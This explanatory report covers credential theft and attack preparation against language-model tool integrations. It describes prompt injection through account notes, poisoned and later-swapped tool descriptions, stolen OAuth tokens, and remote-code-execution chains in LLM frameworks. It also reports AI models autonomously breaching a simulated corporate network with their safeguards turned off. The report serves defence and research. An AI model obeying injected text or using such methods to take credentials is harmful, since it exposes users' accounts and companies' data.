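# Attack preparation and credential theft against language model tool and plugin integrations

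## How language models use tools, and what the credentials do

A tool integration is a connection that lets a language model read from or act on another program or service, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a code repository. A language model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. Engineers call the model an agent when it runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. Mailboxes and databases restrict access, so nearly every useful integration needs a credential, which is a password, key, token or anything else that a computer system accepts as proof of identity or permission.

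Attackers who want to abuse these connections usually prepare first by obtaining software that finds vulnerabilities, automating the exploits, and acquiring working credentials. An attacker with a valid credential may not need a vulnerability. A credential's value depends on where it sits in the chain between the user, the model and the service.

### The sales assistant

Take a fictional firm, Larkfield, that sells scheduling software to clinics. Its sales team uses an assistant built on a commercial language model, and the assistant reaches three services through three credentials:

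- The mail token lets the assistant read and send mail in a salesperson's name. The salesperson granted it through OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one application act on their account in another without sharing a password.
- The database key belongs to a service account, meaning an account for a program instead of a person. It opens every customer record.
- The repository token lets the assistant check whether a bug fix has shipped. An engineer created it in a hurry, with no expiry date, and it covers every repository that the engineer can open.

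The repository token grants more access than the job requires, which is fairly common. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes users of a GitHub integration granting blanket access, which let tools read private repositories and write to public ones.

Larkfield also has a fourth secret, the API key with which it pays for the model. That key opens none of the three services.

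### One tool call from start to finish

A salesperson asks the assistant when Northgate Clinic's contract runs out.

1. The assistant's application recognises the salesperson by a session cookie in the browser. It sends the question to the model provider together with Larkfield's API key, so that the provider knows whom to bill. The browser holds the cookie and Larkfield's server holds the API key.
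2. The application also sends descriptions of the available tools. Each has a name, an explanation in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it takes. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the provider inserts these definitions into the system message, the standing instructions that the model reads before the question. They should contain no secrets.
3. The model writes a call, which is a short piece of structured text naming the database tool and giving "Northgate Clinic" as the input. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The call contains no secret either.
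4. The application may ask the salesperson to approve the call. It then hands the call to a separate program, which presents the database key to the database and runs the query. Only this program and the database handle the key.
5. The program returns the contract date, along with the notes on the account, and the application adds this text to the model's input. The model answers the salesperson or writes another call.

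A model can use a database without seeing the database key. This separation depends on good design and isn't guaranteed. A developer can paste a key into a prompt, or a tool can return a file that contains one.

Mail works a little differently at step 4 because the mail provider runs the tool on its own servers, so the application has to send the mail token across the network. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the open standard that most agents now use to connect to tools, requires the token to accompany every web request. Programs that run on the same machine as the application should instead take their credentials from the environment, the settings that a program receives when it starts. These programs run with the same privileges as the application that launched them, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns, so a malicious one can access whatever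 the application can.

Sometimes the model provider calls the tool itself. A developer who uses OpenAI's interface for remote tools sends both an API key, which is used to bill for the model, and an OAuth token, which gives access to the outside service. OpenAI passes the token to that service and does not store it, so the developer has to send it again with each request. During the request, however, OpenAI has the token as well as the developer and the outside service.

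Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, divide a system that connects a language model to tools into six layers with different owners: the model provider, the application, the client software that uses the protocol, the server that runs the tools, the network, and the registries from which people download servers. They place the client software close to users' credentials, and argue that existing defences focus on the tools and do little to protect the application, network and registry layers.

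### Prompt injection

Steps 2 and 5 both put text from outside the conversation into the model's input. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, to make the model treat it as an instruction. If a customer can write in the account notes at Larkfield, the notes returned with the contract date could include a sentence telling the assistant to forward mail. The model receives the salesperson's question and the customer's sentence as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which one has authority.

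Tool descriptions can also steer a model before any tool has run. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected an application to a trusted WhatsApp tool server and a malicious one. The malicious server's descriptions steered the application into exposing WhatsApp messages without notifying the user. That server had presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use, so a user who checked the description at installation would have found nothing wrong. The demonstration provides little evidence of how often criminals use this method, but it shows that approving a tool once is weak protection if its description can change later.

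Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users try to persuade a model to ignore its restrictions. It also differs from credential theft. The attacker in the WhatsApp case did not need to obtain a credential for the messages, because the trusted server already had access and the agent used it on the attacker's behalf. A prompt injection can lead to credential theft if it gets the agent to reveal a key, but the two require different defences. For example, replacing Larkfield's mail token would not remove a malicious sentence from the account notes.

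### From plugins to skills

The names for tool use have changed more than the basic sequence. OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, which let the chatbot call outside services, and a few months later gave developers the same ability under the name function calling, now also known as tool calling. Developers who followed Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)*, an early guide, had to supply every tool themselves, whereas Anthropic now runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. At first, each pairing of application and service needed its own connecting code. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to standardise that code. A service offers its tools through a program called an MCP server, and any compatible application can list and call them. The first specification, from Model Context Protocol (2024), recommended that a human be able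 to deny tool calls, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) still recommends this, but it has never been a requirement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have all adopted the protocol, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. By July 2026 the main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the maintainers' release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), and Anthropic's own directory listed over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, are packages of written instructions and code that teach an agent a task. A skill does not by itself open a connection to a service, but its code may run with whatever access the agent already has. The term "plugin" has also come back into use, and OpenAI's *Authentication*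 uses it for add-ons for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex that can connect through MCP servers.

### The kinds of credential

The lifetimes below are common settings, but each provider chooses its own. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens without specifying a lifetime.

| Credential | At Larkfield | Usual life | What a thief gains |
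| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password | A salesperson's mail login | Until someone changes it | A new login as that person, unless a second factor blocks it |
| API key, including personal access tokens | The key that pays for the model; the repository token | Months or years, often with no end date | Everything the key permits, usually from any computer |
| OAuth access token | The mail token | Minutes to hours, often about one hour | The permitted actions, until the token expires |
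| OAuth refresh token | A companion to the mail token, which renews it | Days to months, sometimes until revocation | A supply of new access tokens |
| Session cookie | The salesperson's login to the assistant | Hours to weeks | The open session, usually without a password or second factor |
| Service account key | The database key | Often as long as the program is in use | The program's full reach, with no person who might notice odd activity |

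Personal agents that employees connect to work systems on their own initiative use most of these. The Hacker News article *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), which argues for managing such agents through identity controls, lists OAuth consent, passwords saved in the agent's browser, API keys, personal access tokens, and access to whatever is on the employee's laptop. When an agent signs in with a saved password, the login appears to come from the employee.

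The application gets its mail token through OAuth. When the salesperson first uses the mail tool, the application opens the mail provider's login page, where the salesperson signs in and sees a list of the permissions the application wants. These permissions, called scopes, are the actions that the token will allow. If the salesperson agrees, the provider's authorization server sends back a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token and often a refresh token. The password never reaches the assistant. In a company, an administrator can also authorise a connection once for everybody, in which case the salesperson may never see the list of scopes.

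A refresh token is more valuable to a thief than an access token because it outlives the access tokens it produces. Some applications must also present a secret of their own to renew a token, so the thief would need that too. For applications that cannot keep such a secret, such as those that run entirely on a user's device, MCP requires the authorization server to issue a new refresh token each time the application uses the old one. NSA complained in May 2026 that the core specification did not mandate any management of a token's life. The July text is firmer than that complaint suggests because it requires this replacement, but it still only recommends short-lived access tokens. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server may require no credential at all.

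A stolen access token can do whatever its scopes allow, which can be more than the assistant's tools do. In OpenAI's older built-in connectors, for example, the Outlook mail tools only read messages, and they need a read-only scope. The Gmail tools also only read messages, but most of them need a scope called "modify", which in Google's system also allows sending mail. A thief with that token could therefore send mail without using the assistant's tools, even though a user who looked at the list of Gmail tools would conclude that the assistant could not send anything.

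### Why a stolen token works elsewhere

The mail token is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it with no further proof of identity. It is a string of characters sent in a header of each request. The server that receives it should check who issued the token, which service it is for, whether it has expired and which scopes it includes. These checks examine only the token, so a copy sent from a thief's computer also passes them. According to MCP's security guidance, requests made with stolen tokens appear legitimate to the server, and attackers may find tokens in the application's storage or in a server's cache or logs.

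An OAuth token can specify its audience, the service it is meant for, and MCP servers must reject tokens issued for another service. They also must not pass a user's token along to other services; a server that needs to call one has to obtain a separate token. If developers ignore these rules, an attacker who compromises one service can reuse its tokens at others that accept them. Following the rules limits Larkfield's stolen mail token to mail, though the attacker can still use it to access mail from anywhere.

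To stop a thief from using a stolen token, the server has to check something the thief cannot copy along with the token. ChatGPT, for instance, presents a certificate when it connects to an MCP server, and a server that requires the certificate would reject the same token from an unknown computer. OpenAI lets each server's operator decide whether to check it.

### The model, the bill and the services

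Reports of a "hacked AI assistant" can refer to at least three different targets, and the damage depends on which one the attacker reached.

An attack on the model aims to copy it, learn how it works or change its behaviour. Larkfield rents its model, so copying it would mean breaking into the provider, and Larkfield's credentials would be little help with that. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques from the US non-profit MITRE, lists access to a model and theft of credentials as separate aims.

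Thieves target the account that pays for the model because computing time costs money. A thief with Larkfield's API key can run the model at Larkfield's expense or sell that access to others, a practice known as LLMjacking. The key may also expose files or conversations that Larkfield has stored with the provider. It would not give access to the customer database. A thief also could not expect to collect OAuth tokens from OpenAI's interface, because it does not store the ones developers send through it.

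An attack would harm Larkfield's customers through the services behind the tools. An attacker with the database key can read every customer record without going through the model, so the assistant's logs would contain nothing unusual. An attacker without any key can still go through the agent, by prompt injection or by taking over a salesperson's session. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* explains that an agent may have tools its users cannot reach directly, so this second route can give an attacker more access than the user has. No salesperson at Larkfield has a login to the code repository, but anyone who controls a salesperson's session can ask the assistant to read the code.

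## How the preparatory steps are classified

Security teams need shared names for what attackers do so that they can compare intrusions at different companies. Many use the names in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of how attackers behave in real intrusions. MITRE built ATLAS, the counterpart for attacks on AI systems, with the same structure.

### Tactics and techniques

A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. An attacker who wants Larkfield's database key is pursuing the tactic Credential Access. Reading the key from the assistant's settings is one technique, and getting the assistant to look for keys in old emails is another. A technique can serve more than one tactic. Logging in with a salesperson's stolen password counts as Valid Accounts, which MITRE lists under both Initial Access and Privilege Escalation. The login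 may let an outsider in or give more permissions to someone already inside.

ATT&CK is the larger catalogue. Version 20, from October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) mentions AI-focused techniques among the additions. The July 2026 ATLAS data from MITRE (2026), which appears to be the latest release, has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, up from 66 techniques in September 2025. Much of the growth concerns agents, and MITRE adapted some of the agent techniques from a catalogue by Zenity, which sells security products for agents.

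MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues refer to each other, but MITRE updates them separately. The April 2026 release of ATT&CK split the Defense Evasion tactic in two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), while ATLAS still had the single tactic in July. A team that translates between the catalogues therefore has to check which versions it is using.

Neither catalogue has a tactic called preparation. Three ATLAS tactics cover most of it:

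- **Reconnaissance** is gathering information about the target, for example by reading Larkfield's engineering blog to learn which tools the assistant uses.
- **Resource Development** is creating, buying or stealing what the attack needs, including software, infrastructure and accounts.
- **AI Attack Staging** is tailoring the attack to the target and testing it.

Credential theft has its own tactic, which MITRE places ninth in the sequence, after Initial Access. That position fits an attacker who is already inside Larkfield and wants more credentials. It fits less well when an attacker steals a token from a supplier's laptop to enter Larkfield later, because the theft is an intrusion for the supplier but preparation from Larkfield's point of view.

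The classification can help defenders decide which steps to block. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques. The team then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. MITRE (2026) reports that its researchers have also begun turning techniques into exercises that defenders can run, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

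The catalogues also remain usable when attackers automate their work with AI. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that such frameworks make intrusions faster and more numerous. The frameworks do not change attackers' tactics and techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

### Maturity labels

ATLAS includes techniques that no criminal is known to have used, so MITRE began labelling each one in September 2025 with the level of evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced the labels:

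- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, or in a red-team exercise, in which people attack a system to test it.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident involving an AI system.

The table lists the labels in the July 2026 data for the techniques most relevant here. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to a language model.

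| Technique | What the attacker does | Tactic | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obtain Capabilities | Gets software or models from someone else | Resource Development | Realized |
| Obtain Capabilities: Adversarial AI Attack Implementations | Gets published code for attacking AI, often from researchers | Resource Development | Realized |
| Obtain Capabilities: Software Tools | Gets ordinary software, such as a vulnerability scanner, for malicious use | Resource Development | Realized |
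| Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI | Gets a generative model to help with the attack | Resource Development | Realized |
| Develop Capabilities | Builds new tools for the attack | Resource Development | Realized |
| Establish Accounts | Opens new accounts with services | Resource Development | Realized |
| Valid Accounts | Obtains and uses the credentials of an existing account | Initial Access; Privilege Escalation | Realized |
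| Unsecured Credentials | Finds badly stored credentials on a compromised system | Credential Access | Realized |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Reads keys and tokens from an agent's settings | Credential Access | Demonstrated |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | Uses a model to retrieve credentials from indexed documents | Credential Access | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Uses an agent's tools to find credentials in mail, files or code | Credential Access | Demonstrated |
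| Exploitation for Credential Access | Uses a software flaw to collect credentials | Credential Access | Demonstrated |
| Steal Web Session Cookie | Copies the cookie of a user who has logged in | Credential Access | Demonstrated |
| Application Access Token | Uses a stolen token in place of a login | Lateral Movement | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Makes an agent call its tools | Execution; Privilege Escalation; Lateral Movement | Demonstrated |

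The last technique was once called LLM Plugin Compromise, and older reports use that name. The new name is more accurate because the attacker only needs to control an agent that is allowed to call the tool, and doesn't have to break into the tool itself.

Every Resource Development row in the table is Realized, but this is weak evidence about tool integrations because nearly every attack on any system uses some software. The credential rows are more informative. Of the seven techniques MITRE lists under Credential Access, only Unsecured Credentials, a general technique that predates agents, is Realized. The three that depend on an agent's settings, documents or tools are all Demonstrated.

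Criminals routinely steal session cookies, but the label depends on whether MITRE has recorded a suitable case involving an AI system. One such case is enough for a technique to be labeled Realized, so the label does not measure how common the technique is.

The labels are not always consistent. AI Agent Tool Invocation is labeled only Demonstrated, while Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation is labeled Realized. An attacker can't destroy data through an agent's tool without invoking the tool, so the Demonstrated label is probably out of date.

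A general label can also overstate the evidence for a particular version of an attack. Prompt injection as a whole is classified as Realized, but indirect prompt injection, the kind a customer could place in Larkfield's account notes, is only Demonstrated. Tool poisoning is Realized because of tools with hidden malicious code. Poisoning a tool's description, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, is Demonstrated, and planting instructions in a malicious tool's results is only Feasible.

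### Cases on the boundary

If a broker sells an attacker Larkfield's database key, the purchase fits MITRE's Resource Development tactic, which includes buying resources. The ATT&CK technique Acquire Access covers buying an existing way into a target, so it fits more closely than three related techniques. Establish Accounts covers creating accounts, not buying access to existing ones. Gather Victim Identity Information, a Reconnaissance technique, mentions credentials and leaks on the black market. Valid Accounts covers both obtaining and using credentials, but its tactics describe what happens when the attacker logs in. An analyst would do best to record the purchase as Resource Development and the first login as Valid Accounts, because different people can observe the two events.

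The classification changes if the broker sells the key Larkfield uses to pay for its model. An attacker might want that key only to run attack software against somebody else, and the purchase would then be Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on attackers who run their frameworks on cheap open models or through "illegal API resellers". Resellers may sell stolen keys, and the companies that lose them may have no connection to the eventual targets.

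An attacker downloads the same open-source MCP server that Larkfield uses and scans the copy for vulnerabilities. Obtaining the scanner falls under Obtain Capabilities: Software Tools. No entry exactly matches the scan itself. Verify Attack, under AI Attack Staging, covers testing against an offline copy of the target model, but an MCP server is not a model. If the scan finds a flaw and the attacker writes code to exploit it, that is Develop Capabilities. Scanning Larkfield's live server instead would be Reconnaissance, and Larkfield might notice the requests. Larkfield's own engineers might run the same scan on a private copy to find flaws before an attacker does, so the category depends on the purpose of the scan.

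In the July data, uploading a poisoned tool to a registry is Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools, under Resource Development, even if nobody has installed the tool. When Larkfield installs it, the attack becomes AI Supply Chain Compromise, under Initial Access, and when the assistant calls it, the attack reaches Execution. All three techniques are Realized. The boundary between Initial Access and Execution is less clear than these categories suggest, because a malicious description can influence the assistant as soon as the tool is connected, before any call.

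An attacker can also add the malicious part after people have adopted the tool, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Preparation then continues after the victim has installed the tool, so "before the attack" does not always mean "before installation".

### OWASP's lists and MCP-DPT

OWASP, a software security non-profit, sorts problems by the weakness in the defender's system. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025) includes prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain risks and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025) adds categories such as tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges. OWASP has also drafted a list for MCP, whose first entry covers badly managed tokens and exposed secrets.

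Larkfield's repository token is already a problem under OWASP's lists because it covers too many repositories and never expires. In ATLAS, it becomes part of an attack only when somebody takes or uses it. OWASP's approach is more useful for checking a design, while ATLAS is more useful to an investigator reconstructing an intrusion. Apart from the supply chain, OWASP's lists cover little of the preparation, because a broker's sale or a private scan is not a weakness in the defender's system.

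MCP-DPT sorts threats by where the defence belongs. Rostamzadeh and colleagues assigned 49 attacks from the research literature to the six layers of an MCP system, each attack to one layer. The primary defence layer is the earliest point where someone has enough authority and information to prevent the attack. The secondary layer limits the damage if that fails. For a rug pull, the primary layer is the registry, which can check a tool when its developer submits it. The registry cannot monitor what the tool does months later on a customer's machine, so the secondary layer is the application that runs the agent.

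The taxonomy makes the application primarily responsible for preventing credential theft and token theft. But it defines credential theft narrowly, as guiding an agent into exposing secrets that its tools can reach. This excludes a key that malware copied from a laptop or that a broker sold. The taxonomy also omits the private scan, since no part of the MCP system can stop it.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also compared 13 defensive products with their list. The best product for the application layer covered 38% of the attacks there, while one product covered all the attacks at the registry layer. They write that only one product covers any attacks on the network layer, though their own table credits two others with 25% each. These figures are judgements about which attacks a product is positioned to address. The researchers did not measure how many attacks the products stopped, so the percentages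 are better evidence of which areas are neglected than of how well the products protect.

### Gaps in ATLAS

ATLAS gained its first group of agent techniques in autumn 2025. The previous release addressed broad AI threats, according to Zenity's announcement of the update. The July 2026 ATLAS data covers credentials in agent settings, credentials found through tools, rug pulls, and poisoned tool descriptions, code and results.

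Rostamzadeh and colleagues criticize MCP security researchers for cataloguing attacks without saying who should stop them. The criticism applies only partly to ATLAS, which they did not include in their comparison. MITRE links techniques to mitigations and labels each mitigation by type (policy or technical) and by the project stage at which it applies, but does not assign mitigations to the owners of an MCP system's layers. Larkfield could learn from ATLAS that it should restrict a tool's permissions, but would still have to work out whether to do this in its own application or leave it to the company that runs the MCP server.

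ATLAS still has gaps that matter for credentials. In June 2026 it added separate techniques for stealing and using a session cookie. For application tokens, which include the OAuth tokens behind many tool integrations, it has a technique for using a stolen token but no separate one for stealing it. ATT&CK covers that theft under Steal Application Access Token. ATLAS also has no technique for intercepting traffic between an MCP client and a server.

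One smaller error is that Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion both point to the ATT&CK entry for Exploitation for Defense Evasion. Software that joins the two catalogues automatically would therefore classify credential theft as defense evasion.

### Whether anyone can prevent preparation

ATT&CK's standard advice on many preparatory techniques is that preventive controls can't easily stop them, because they happen outside the reach of a company's defences. The argument runs as follows:

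1. Attackers can obtain tools, test attacks and acquire credentials on computers and markets that the target does not control.
2. A defender can prevent only what it can observe or control.
3. A defender therefore cannot prevent preparation, and should spend its effort on the stages that follow.

The first premise is well supported. MITRE notes that staging is difficult to mitigate because attackers can do some of it offline. It also notes that they may verify an attack with very few requests or on a private copy. Restricting the tools would not help much. The NCSC passage that Whitehouse quotes describes the tools available to attacking agents as common ones that give a typical attacker no new capability, and defenders use many of the same scanners.

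But the premise is not true of every step. Several leave traces:

- **Testing a key.** To find out whether a stolen key works, an attacker usually has to present it to the service that issued it. MITRE describes attackers using software to check stolen credentials with several AI providers and list the models available to each. The label on that technique is Realized.
- **Scanning a live server.** The requests reach the target or its hosting company, either of which can log them.
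- **Publishing a poisoned tool.** The attacker wants people to find the tool, so the registry and outside researchers can find it too.
- **Opening accounts and downloading files.** The service has a record of the account. A victim that hosts its own public files may have a record of who downloaded them.

The second premise treats the defender as a single party. Larkfield cannot see an upload to a registry or a new account at a model provider, but the registry and the provider can. MCP-DPT is useful here because it addresses which party could act first. In practice, though, the party with the evidence may have no reason to look and may not know whom to warn.

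The conclusion also omits that a defender can make the results of preparation useless without preventing the preparation itself. If Larkfield revokes its database key, the broker's copy stops working, even though Larkfield never saw the sale. A short-lived token expires even if nobody detects the theft. Fixing a vulnerability also makes an exploit useless, but Larkfield has to know about the flaw and may have to wait for someone else to fix it, whereas it can replace its own key at any time.

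Attackers may test their access with a single request that looks like normal use, and they may go straight on to steal data. Removing a poisoned tool from a registry does not remove installed copies. Revoking a key does not stop a prompt injection, and the replacement key will also be exposed if the thief still controls the machine that stores it.

On balance, the original argument is right about obtaining software and testing it in private, but too pessimistic about credentials. Whether Larkfield can prevent the use of a stolen key depends largely on how soon the thief tries to use it. If the key sits in a broker's inventory for a month, Larkfield has a month to make it useless through routine replacement. Replacing keys every month would not stop a thief who uses one within minutes, and the automated frameworks that CISA describes are likely to make such rapid use more common.

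## Tools that find vulnerabilities in tool integrations

An attacker who has no credential for Larkfield's database can look for a vulnerability instead. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program's design, code or settings that lets someone do something its owner did not intend to allow. Testers and attackers use much the same methods to find one:

- **Scanning:** a scanner compares a system with a list of known weaknesses. It might report that Larkfield runs an old version of an MCP server with a published flaw, or that the server answers requests from anybody. It usually misses flaws that are not on its list.
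- **Static analysis:** the tool examines a program's code without running it, for example to trace whether text typed by a user can reach a function that deletes files. It can find new flaws, but some of the paths it reports turn out to be harmless.
- **Fuzzing:** the tool runs the program on large numbers of odd or malformed inputs and records crashes and other misbehaviour.

Fuzzing is harder when a language model sits between the input and the code. The model may respond differently to the same input on different runs, and if it refuses, that is poor evidence that the code is safe.

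Exploiting a vulnerability takes more than finding it. Suppose static analysis shows that text from Larkfield's account notes can reach a function that runs commands on the server. An attacker still has to write a note that makes the model pass the right text to that function, get that text past any filter, and find something valuable on the server. An exploit is the code or text that achieves this. Larkfield's engineers, however, can repair the function as soon as they find it, without proving that an attack would work.

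### Common flaws in integrations

Some applications run code that a model has written. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to risks for companies and public authorities, gives the example of a website that solves mathematical problems by having a model write a program for each one and then running it. An attacker can word a problem so that the model writes harmful code, such as code that returns the contents of a connected database. This is remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's computer. A related flaw, SQL injection, affects applications that run database queries written by a model without checking them.

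A simpler flaw is missing authentication, where a server carries out requests without checking who sent them. MCP permits this, and it may be reasonable for a server that only one program on one laptop can reach. If somebody later exposes that server to the internet, anyone can use its tools and the credentials it holds.

MCP servers can also mishandle file paths and commands. Suppose Larkfield adds a tool for reading files in a folder called "reports". If the tool only checks that a requested path begins with "reports", it will also read files in a neighbouring folder called "reports-private". If a tool builds a system command by pasting in the model's input, part of that input may run as a second command. Developers can avoid both errors by keeping inputs separate from the command and by working out which file a path leads to before opening it. They may skip these checks because the input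 comes from their own assistant, but a prompt injection can influence what the assistant writes.

OAuth flows go wrong in subtler ways, and ChatGPT's plugins provided some well-documented early cases. In March 2024, the API security company Salt Security (2024) disclosed flaws that could have exposed users' accounts on other services. Its researchers had discovered the problem in June 2023, according to TechTarget.

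One flaw was in ChatGPT itself, which did not check that the person who completed an OAuth login was the one who started it. SecurityWeek describes how an attacker could get a victim to click a link that installed a malicious plugin, connected with the attacker's credentials, without asking the victim to confirm. The plugin could then pass the victim's messages to the attacker, including any passwords in them.

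Another flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that companies used to build plugins. According to CTech, PluginLab did not properly authenticate users, so an attacker could submit another person's user ID and receive a code that represented that person. With the plugin AskTheCode, this could have given the attacker access to the victim's GitHub account. Several plugins also allowed redirection manipulation, in which an attacker sends the victim a link altered to deliver the login code to an address the attacker chose.

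The vendors fixed the flaws, and the researchers saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them. The flaws are useful examples mainly because an attacker would not have had to break the OAuth standard or guess a password. An ordinary scanner could easily miss the first flaw, because each step of the login works and the error is a missing check between steps.

### The call-chain study

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) carried out the first systematic search for remote code execution vulnerabilities in software built around language models. They examined frameworks (collections of ready-made code for building applications) such as LangChain. A flaw in a framework matters more than a flaw in one application because every application that uses the affected function may inherit it.

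The researchers traced call chains, the sequences of functions through which one part of a program reaches another. Their tool, LLMSmith, worked backwards:

1. It started from functions known to execute code.
2. It searched the framework for files that mentioned one of those functions, and identified the functions in those files that called it.
3. It repeated the search for each caller until it reached a function that application developers use directly.

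Working backwards saved much time because LLMSmith could ignore most of the code, and LangChain alone had more than 1,600 files. LLMSmith extracted 51 chains from 11 frameworks in under a minute. PyCG, a general tool for mapping calls, found only 13 and failed to finish within an hour on four of the frameworks.

LLMSmith gained speed by not tracing what data moved along each chain, so the researchers checked the chains by hand and found that 44 of the 51 could run arbitrary code. In some of the others, an attacker could not control what the dangerous function received. The researchers counted no vulnerability in Auto-GPT, an early agent with two chains, because it ran the code in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. However, other researchers had earlier found a way out of Auto-GPT's container.

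The study reported 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. Six received 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. In most of the frameworks, the chains averaged between two and six functions, so the flaws were not deeply hidden. Developers had passed a model's output to a function that would run it.

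Liu and colleagues then tested 51 public applications, including 24 whose source code they could read. Because a model may invent a plausible result for a program it never ran, they first set calculations that a model was unlikely to get right without running code. Next, they tried to run commands and to reach outside computers from the application's server.

| Outcome | Source code available | Source code unavailable |
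| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack succeeded | 14 | 3 |
| Application did not work properly | 7 | 6 |
| Application could not run code | 1 | 9 |
| Application restricted users' prompts | 1 | 2 |
| Application protected its code execution | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unknown reason | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 27 |

The attack succeeded on 17 of 51 applications. Of the 34 applications where it failed, 13 were broken and 10 could not run code. Excluding those 23, the attack succeeded on 17 of 28. The researchers had looked for applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so neither figure is an estimate for applications in general.

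Access to source code appears to help an attacker a lot, but some of the gap in success rates must come from how the researchers chose the applications. They chose the ones with public code because the code called a vulnerable function, and chose the others mainly from their descriptions in app directories.

Fourteen applications let the researchers take full control of the server. They write that most applications kept their OpenAI API key in the server's environment settings, where an attacker who can run code can read it. An attacker who exploits such a coding error can therefore steal the key even if the model never sees it. Two applications avoided the problem by running the model's code in the user's browser, which kept it away from the server but made the applications slower to load and less capable.

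The flaws were also hard to fix. After the developers of the LlamaIndex framework fixed one function, the researchers bypassed the fix through third-party software that the function was allowed to use.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent*, published after the call-chain study, automates more of the search for flaws in which untrusted input reaches a dangerous function. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) cites both papers and revisits classic web vulnerabilities in applications built on language models. The researchers also released their test application so that others can study the same flaws without attacking a real service.

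### What AI models can find unaided

Liu and colleagues had to write LLMSmith and check its results themselves, but the best current models can build their own tools. The clearest evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how OpenAI's models performed on a simulated company network.

The institute's earlier networks had a deliberately weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had no such route and stronger security controls. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The results were as follows:

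| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools, behavior AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. Progress has been very quick. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

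Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in some respects. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would refuse some of what the tested ones did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A noisy attack that would set off alarms at a well-monitored company could succeed here. The result is still strong evidence that a model can get through a hardened network on its own, but weaker evidence that it could do so unnoticed.

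It also concerns a whole network, while an attacker preparing to abuse a tool integration may only need a flaw in one program. FrontierCyber, the security company Irregular's set of tests on real software and hardware, is a more direct measure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy challenges (63% versus 14%), medium ones (30% versus 15%) and hard ones (39% versus 17%). Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are probably only a rough guide.

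These tests did not focus on MCP servers. But MCP servers are ordinary software, and many are open source, so there is little reason to expect models to be worse at finding flaws in them than in other software.

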